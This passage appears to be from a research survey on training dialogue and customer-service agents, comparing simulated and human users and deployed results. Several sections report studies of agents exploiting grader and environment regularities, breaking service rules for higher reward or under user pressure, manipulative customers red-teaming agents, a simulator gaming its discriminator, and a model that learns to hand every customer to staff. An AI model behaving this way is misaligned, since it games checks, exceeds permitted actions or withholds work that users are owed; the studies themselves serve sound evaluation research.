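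Early transfer methods looked for slots that play similar roles. *Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes two such approaches. One extended a task with extra slots, and needed either many shared slots or similarities assigned by hand. The other compared how slots' values were distributed in each task's database, so it needed access to both.

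Mo and colleagues' own method learns the correspondences from a few conversations about the new task. It translates a new state $h$ and a possible reply $y$ into the terms of the old task and looks up their value there:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(h, y) = Q_{\text{old}}\big(f(h), g(y)\big)$$

The translations $f$ and $g$ consist of probabilities. If a hotel's star rating corresponds to a restaurant's price range with probability 0.7 and to its area with probability 0.3, the old policy treats a question about stars mostly like a question about price. The method learns a similar table for types of utterance, such as informing or confirming, in case two systems label them differently. Training adjusts both tables so that the borrowed values fit the rewards in the new conversations, and it favours translations in which corresponding utterances are about equally frequent in both tasks.

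One experiment transferred a policy from Cambridge restaurants to Cambridge hotels, using 40 restaurant conversations with people and up to 20 hotel conversations. In tests with a simulator, the transferred policy clearly outperformed one trained from scratch once it had more than 7 hotel conversations. With more than 12, it came close to a version that started with the correct table for matching utterance types between the tasks. But the two tasks are closely related, and the correct table matched each type with itself. The method was meant for transferring policies between systems built by different companies, which would be harder.

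### Language-model agents in unfamiliar services

A language model writes its tool calls as text, so it can call a tool it has never used if the prompt describes it, but this doesn't guarantee that it will use the tool well. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, point out that an agent can earn rewards by exploiting regularities of its training environment, such as the format of the tools, the templates behind the tasks or how the grader reads answers. Held-out tasks from the same environment share those regularities, so testing on them cannot reveal the problem.

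In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on airline and retail tasks only, then tested them on telephone support and banking. They compared GRPO using only the final outcome with a version that also uses the customer's reactions. The table gives success rates in percent, and those after reinforcement learning are averages over three training runs. Tau3-bench is the successor to tau2-bench.

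| Model size and training | Telecom, tau2-bench | Telecom, tau3-bench | Banking, tau3-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, imitation only | 2.6 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| 8 billion, then outcome reward | 30.7 | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| 8 billion, then outcome and reactions | 41.2 | 53.5 | 3.4 |
| 14 billion, imitation only | 1.8 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| 14 billion, then outcome reward | 26.3 | 50.6 | 3.8 |
| 14 billion, then outcome and reactions | 83.6 | 82.7 | 7.2 |

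The outcome reward alone raised telecom scores by 24 to 34 points in three of the four comparisons, although the reinforcement learning included no telecom tasks. In the fourth, it added less than a point. Banking scores hardly changed. Banking tasks require the agent to find the relevant rules in an unorganised collection of documents, a skill the airline and retail tasks may not have exercised.

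The simulated customer privately labels each of its replies so that training can use its reactions. The stretch of the agent's work before a reply scores +1 if the customer confirms something, ends the conversation or supplies a detail the agent asked for, and −1 if the customer asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind. The program compares this score with those of other attempts at the same point and adds half the result to the outcome advantage. In a test with the smaller model, assigning the signs at random removed the gain on telecom.

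Telecom customers carry out many of the steps on their own phones, so they often report in their next message whether an instruction worked. On tau2-bench, the larger agent trained with reactions solved 73 telecom tasks that the outcome-only agent failed. In 68 of those, the outcome-only agent had exceeded the error limit, so learning to recover from rejected tool calls could also account for much of the gain.

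Other studies report smaller gains. *SEAL* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on one tool-use benchmark changed the average score on unfamiliar tools by about one point. Letting the training environment develop along with the agent worked better, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's score on tau2-bench's retail tasks from 16.7% to 26.3%. Mehta and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 long tasks in 27 categories, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It gained 5.3 points on tau2-bench and between 2.8 and 9.6 on four other outside benchmarks, but these gains are measured against the untrained model and so combine the effects of both stages. An agent trained in the simulated customer-support department of *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) improved by 7.4% on tau2-bench's retail tasks.

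Modecrua and colleagues also tested an airline-trained agent on retail and telecom tasks, where it passed 77.4% and 32.0% of trials. They give no scores for the untrained model on those tasks, so the results don't show how much the airline training helped.

### Users who press for an exception

Some users give the agent everything it needs and are still hard to serve. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who requested unavailable services, went off topic, lost patience or sent incomplete messages. The agent still eventually received every necessary detail, but its success rate fell significantly. Small models trained only with cooperative customers improved much less with difficult ones. Agents also handed difficult customers over to human staff too readily, so the researchers excluded the eight tasks where a handover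 was the right outcome, because an agent could have passed them just by giving up.

Customers may also insist on something that the service's rules forbid. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) includes such customers in a harder extension of tau2-bench, where models that had scored near the maximum on the original did worse. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested service agents against customers who deliberately manipulate them and found that existing protections helped but were insufficient.

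These benchmarks do not show whether training for task success makes an agent more or less likely to give in. The only direct before-and-after evidence seems to be individual conversations. In one from Modecrua and colleagues, a customer repeatedly flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two flights and change a third. The untrained model failed after 56 turns, while the trained one handled the request correctly in 28. The untrained model had understood the cancellation rules but entered the wrong reservation and the wrong airports, so the example mainly shows better tool use, although Modecrua and colleagues count it as resistance to manipulation.

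*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling upset users, provides a clearer example. A customer demanded a full refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit, and threatened to leave bad reviews. The untrained model repeated the rule every turn, and the customer became angrier. The trained model acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was wrong and offered a solution within the rules, which the customer accepted. Its training rewarded improvement in the customer's emotional state, so the example is little evidence of how a model rewarded for completing tasks would behave.

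*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that training makes agents too willing to proceed and that benchmark scoring reinforces this. Its evidence about training comes from models rewarded for answers that people rated highly. Raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, but a reward based on their ratings differs from one based on checking the final database.

An agent may also break a rule when the user does not press it to. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. On average, they broke 4.7% of the rules that the user had stated and 32.2% of the rules that appeared only in documents. Making the agents more persistent raised these rates to 8.5% and 43.6%. Without added persistence, six models broke the rules that appeared only in documents at least half the time, while the other six did so at most 6.2% of the time.

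In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), persistent agents broke the rule in 65.3% of cases when the user delegated the decision to them, and in 41.7% when the user asked for the basis of each action. The rate averaged 53.7% across users who were silent, agreed or delegated, so a user who raises no objection can be riskier than one who asks questions. Both studies changed the agents' working instructions rather than their training, so neither measures the effect of a success reward.

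Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, did measure that effect, using tasks where an agent could succeed within the rules but get a higher reward by breaking them. In one task, the reward counted completed work, and the agent could complete more by calling an outside service more often than permitted. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and stated the limits in its instructions. Only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, yet after 128 updates the agent broke the rules for a higher reward in 97.9% of attempts at this kind of task. The extra work was real, so a check on the amount of work done would not have detected the violations.

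Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any attempt that breaks a rule. Obeying is optimal if

$$\lambda > V_{\text{break}} - V_{\text{obey}}$$

where the two values are the best rewards available with and without a violation. If breaking the rule earns up to 0.9 and obeying it up to 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. Shen used a penalty of 1. On 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the requirements changed along the way, agents trained with the penalty completed 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on the task reward alone. Both groups did all the required work.

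Shen designed the tasks so that breaking a rule would be advantageous, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often the same incentive arises in ordinary service work. The penalty also depends on a program that can recognise every violation. Violations of a limit on service calls are easy to recognise, but violations of a rule like getting the customer's agreement first are harder.

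## What happens with real people

NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey, learned its dialogue policy entirely from conversations with people. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, made this possible by keeping the problem small. Callers supplied an activity, a town and a time of day, and the system asked for each at most twice. The designers fixed every obvious decision in advance, so the system could not, for example, say goodbye at the start. It learned only whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether to confirm what the recogniser had heard.

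The state consisted of seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence and the number of attempts so far. Of the 62 possible states, 42 offered a choice between two actions, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. During training, the system chose between the two actions at random while 54 AT&T employees from outside the project held 311 conversations with it. Each conversation had an assigned task, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that opens in the morning. A conversation earned 1 point if the final database query matched the task exactly and −1 otherwise, with no turn penalty and no discounting. From these conversations the researchers estimated the transition probabilities and computed the best policy. It starts with an open question, asks more narrowly if it has to ask again, and confirms mainly when the recogniser's confidence is low.

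Another 21 people then held 124 conversations with the learned policy. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good.

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Correctness of the query (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
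| User's verdict on the call (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Easy to find the place" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "NJFun understood" (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Completion and the two measures related to it improved, but the users' ratings did not. The gain in completion came entirely from each person's last four tasks, where it rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two tasks it fell from 66% to 55%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Most of the training conversations came from people who had already made a couple of calls, so the policy may have adapted to such users.

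Random choice is a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with standard designs, using training conversations in which the random choices happened to match a given policy. The task succeeded in 10 of the 12 conversations that matched the learned policy, and in 7 of the 11 that matched a simple design that always asks open questions and always confirms. The difference is not significant, and it is biased in favor of the learned policy, which the researchers had computed from these same conversations. With new users, the learned policy completed 64% of tasks, the same share as the simple design's 7 out of 11 and below the 77% predicted from the estimated decision process. NJFun shows that a few hundred calls are enough to improve on random choices between sensible actions, but it is weak evidence that learning beats a good handwritten policy.

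### From small examples to public telephone lines

NJFun kept only one value for each item it had recognized. A belief state makes better use of uncertain input, but according to Williams, the methods that solved his three-city example could not run a real service. Four slots with 1,000 values each allow 10¹² possible goals, and a direct update of the belief state would take on the order of 10⁴⁸ steps.

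Developers got around this by grouping goals. If a caller to a voice-operated directory seems to say "Jason", the system divides the listings into people called Jason and everyone else, and keeps one probability for each group. If the caller then seems to give a surname, the system divides the groups again. When there are too many groups, it merges the least likely ones, so the update stays fast however long the call lasts.

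A similar shortcut reduces the number of actions. A weather service for $N$ cities has $1 + 2N$ actions: asking for the city, confirming any of the $N$ cities, and giving the forecast for any of them. Confirming an unlikely city is pointless, so the policy only needs to choose among asking, confirming the most likely city, and giving its forecast. Companies also have rules that a policy must never break, such as checking a password before transferring money. Williams describes a handwritten program that lists the permitted actions at each turn and lets the learned policy choose among them, much as NJFun's designers did.

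These systems were trained with simulated users. Williams warns that a policy trained with an overly simple simulator can do well with it but very poorly with more realistic ones or real users. Developers therefore used two user models, a simple one for updating the belief state and a detailed one for training.

By 2010 several groups had tested such systems with paid users. Williams reports that optimised policies completed more tasks than handwritten ones in these tests, and that the first systems were taking calls from the public in that year's Spoken Dialog Challenge. He also reports that nobody knew how best to set the reward, and that developers tried different values until the resulting policy looked reasonable. The developers' own judgement of a good conversation therefore also shaped these policies, and the tests do not show how well a reward chosen without such checks would have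 worked.

### How simulated customers differ from people

Language models have made simulated users far more fluent, but results obtained with them may still not apply to people. Critics claim that simulated users behave differently from people, that benchmarks built on them overstate how often agents succeed, and that policies trained with them fail with people. The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

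Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench. Three people attempted each task, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer and compared four aspects of behaviour:

- *Communication style.* People often wrote fragments. Of their messages, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, while 15.3% of theirs and 49.0% of GPT-4o's contained a polite phrase.
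- *Information.* Simulated customers gave more details at once. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers or email addresses per message, compared with 2.6 for people.
- *Clarification.* GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0%, and it sounded certain ten times as often as people did.
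- *Reaction to errors.* People were more likely to complain or accuse the agent. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

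To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues scored each behaviour by how close its rate $M$ in the simulator is to the rate $H$ in people:

$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o scored about 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The overall index averages six scores: one for each of the four aspects, one for how closely the agent's success rates match those with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and one for how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. DeepSeek fell furthest behind people on communication style, scoring 45.1 to their 87.4.

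Asking a model to behave more naturally did not help overall. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

These measurements have limits. The researchers counted words and phrases, and they counted a change of approach whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The participants were adults in the United States playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake may differ from them too. But only very large measurement errors could explain a gap as large as the one in short messages.

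### Whether benchmarks overstate success

GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its pass rate was higher, up to 77.8%, when the customer was played by most of the general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" because they provide everything the agent needs and stay cooperative when it makes mistakes.

The participants' own mistakes could explain part of the gap. Like Su and colleagues' paid callers, some may have forgotten part of their task, so the agent could do everything they asked and still fail the check on the final database. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out conversations in which the participant had not followed the instructions. But in a sample of 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled, it let through 2 of the 11 bad ones and rejected 6 of the 40 good ones.

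The participants' opinions fit this explanation. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The association between the check and their judgement was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same whether the agent passed or failed.

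Both the check and the participants may be wrong. A customer cannot see whether the agent refunded the wrong card, and the audit by Zhu and colleagues had already found faults in tau-bench's scoring. Some of the passed conversations that people called unsuccessful may also be correct refusals. The survey had a separate answer for requests that the shop's rules forbade, and 81% of the conversations with that answer had passed. Taken at face value, the two percentages imply that people considered roughly 68% of all conversations successful. That is closer than 63.6% to the success rates with simulated customers, but still well below the highest.

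Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap. Their GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 82.4% to 84.4% of tau-bench conversations when other leading models play the customer. Their figure for success with people is 63.6%, the same as Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If they reused that measurement, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a stronger agent than GPT-5.2.

Search systems are a cleaner example because researchers can compare what real and simulated queries retrieve. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found that a model prompted to play a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. When real users' queries retrieved no relevant passage, the simulator's queries retrieved one 57% of the time. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the simulator overestimated the system by 0.136. Telling the model to be brief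 reduced this error to 0.087, and training it on real users' messages reduced it to 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that prompted simulators usually make systems look better than they are. The size of the effect in customer service is less certain, and the evidence does not yet show what happens when an agent learns from such a simulator.

### Whether trained policies fail with people

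To measure how a simulator affects a policy, researchers have to train policies that differ only in the simulator and have people use them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Joseph Suh and colleagues, does this for general-purpose chat assistants. All of them started from the same three-billion-parameter model and learned by GRPO. One trained with a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. Another trained with a version of that 14-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate the users in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

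Two language models judged each whole conversation, which lasted at most five turns, and the reward was the average of their scores. The judges knew what the simulated user wanted, but the assistant did not. The reward included no turn penalty and no check that a task was completed, so we can learn about simulators from the experiment but little about the usual dialogue reward.

In the test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two assistants shown side by side. For at least five turns, they chose the better of the two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply.

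| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People thus noticed no improvement from training with the role-playing model, although it had raised the judges' score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Testing with another simulator would have revealed only part of the problem. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the same assistant's score still rose from 60.9 before training to 72.9 after it, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Most of the first assistant's 12-point gain may reflect qualities that the judges like and people do not, though the tasks in the two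 tests also differed.

A larger fine-tuned simulator produced a significantly better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not. On a benchmark of recorded user requests, assistants trained with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons. Mathematics and programming were exceptions to the general pattern on this benchmark, because assistants trained with the two kinds of simulator did not differ significantly. Suh and colleagues think that success in these areas depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user. Customer service requires both, but they leave tasks like those in tau-bench to future work.

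This experiment shows that a policy can fail to improve for people, which is a weaker result than showing that it fails with them. Earlier booking policies mostly worked, with success rates from about 61% to 93% in the tests that Kreyssig, Shi, Lin and their colleagues ran with people. The choice of simulator changed success rates by up to 30 points within a single test, but none of these tests supports a general claim that policies trained in simulation fail with people.

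### Simulators that learn from human data

The WildChat result suggests training simulators on what people actually write, but that alone is not enough for customer service. Zhou and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned to simulate users or write like people, and their indexes ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, below those of most general-purpose models. The agent succeeded less often with these small models than with people, probably because the models could not follow each task's detailed instructions.

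Newer methods reward the simulator for passing as human. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges how hard it is to tell a simulated reply from what the real user could have written, given that user's earlier messages. On chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions, both language models and people judged that this worked better than training the simulator to match the real reply.

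A simulator can exploit its reward just as a dialogue policy can. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained with a discriminator, a model that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones. When the researchers trained the discriminator only once, the simulator learned to satisfy the discriminator's flawed measure of naturalness and became easier to recognise as artificial. UserLM-2.0 still falls short of real users, and its developers trained and tested it only on chatbot conversations, with a single model as the assistant.

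Phan and colleagues' simulator, MIMESIS, has the most evidence behind it as a training partner. Agents trained with it did better with all nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5. The researchers also used the private thoughts that MIMESIS writes before each message. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's thoughts and next message and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then reinforces the words in the agent's reply that become more probable once the model has seen the note. This method raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1. But all nine test users were programs, so it is unknown whether people would notice either improvement. The only evidence that human data makes a simulator a better training partner for people comes from the writing tasks.

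### Results from deployed systems

Companies can test agents on real customers, who have their own problems and no assigned task. Such tests usually compare a new system with an old one of a completely different kind. For example, *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) reports that a new e-commerce dialogue system raised customer satisfaction and passed fewer customers to human staff over 14 days. Because the old system only looked up answers in a fixed list of questions, the comparison cannot show how much the training method contributed.

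Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, provide a better comparison. They built a support agent for the referral programme of a company whose human operators had answered such questions for years. About a quarter of the factual claims in the operators' replies had no full support in the records available to the agent, so an agent that imitated them would learn to state things it could not know. The researchers instead trained a 27-billion-parameter model by GRPO with a reward whose core is

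$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

Here $p$ measures how well the evidence the agent looked up supports its claims, and $c$ measures how many of the operator's verifiable claims the agent's reply covers, adjusted for whether it addresses the customer's need. A fully supported answer that covers half of those claims earns 0.65. Further terms reward looking things up and penalise rule violations, needless handovers to an operator and excessive length. The agent trained on 4,270 recorded conversations and wrote only the next reply in each. It therefore needed no user simulator, and its reward had no per-turn penalty.

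For nine days, the researchers randomly assigned 19,118 customers to the existing bot or one of four new agents. One had learned by imitating GPT-5.5, and another had been trained with an earlier GRPO reward for resembling the operators' usual answers.

| Agent | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bot | 63.3% | baseline | not reported |
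| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | not reported |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, resembling operators | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

Most of the gain over the old bot came from switching to a language model. Compared with imitation, reinforcement learning with the final reward raised the share of conversations closed by only 2.2 percentage points, but it cut critical errors by more than two thirds. The agent rewarded for resembling operators won 74.2% of the decided comparisons when a judge assessed that resemblance, but it then closed fewer conversations than any other new agent.

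Conversations closed without an operator include those where the customer gave up, so this measure could reward an agent that doesn't help. In a second test, with about 17,500 conversations for each system, the final agent closed 80.8% without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from more customers giving up.

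At Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, more success in simulation did not mean better service. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with their own 31-billion-parameter model. Training on records of the existing service greatly increased the number of simulated cases the model completed, but inspection found more failures in its conversations than in those of GPT-5.4 or the model before this training. Customer satisfaction was 4.6 percentage points lower than with GPT-5.4.

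The researchers then improved the model in five rounds, each time finding the first wrong decision in its failed conversations and preparing a correction. The model made that decision again without seeing the correction, and training moved its probabilities towards those it produced when it could see the correction. This is not reinforcement learning for task success, but the results show that a success rate may reveal little. Simulated success rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, while the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. GPT-5.4's share was 4.60%. In the last two versions, satisfaction was 0.3 and 1.7 points higher than with GPT-5.4.

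Jiang and colleagues also tried preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the corrected decision over the wrong one. With few corrections to train on, the model learned to hand every customer to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.
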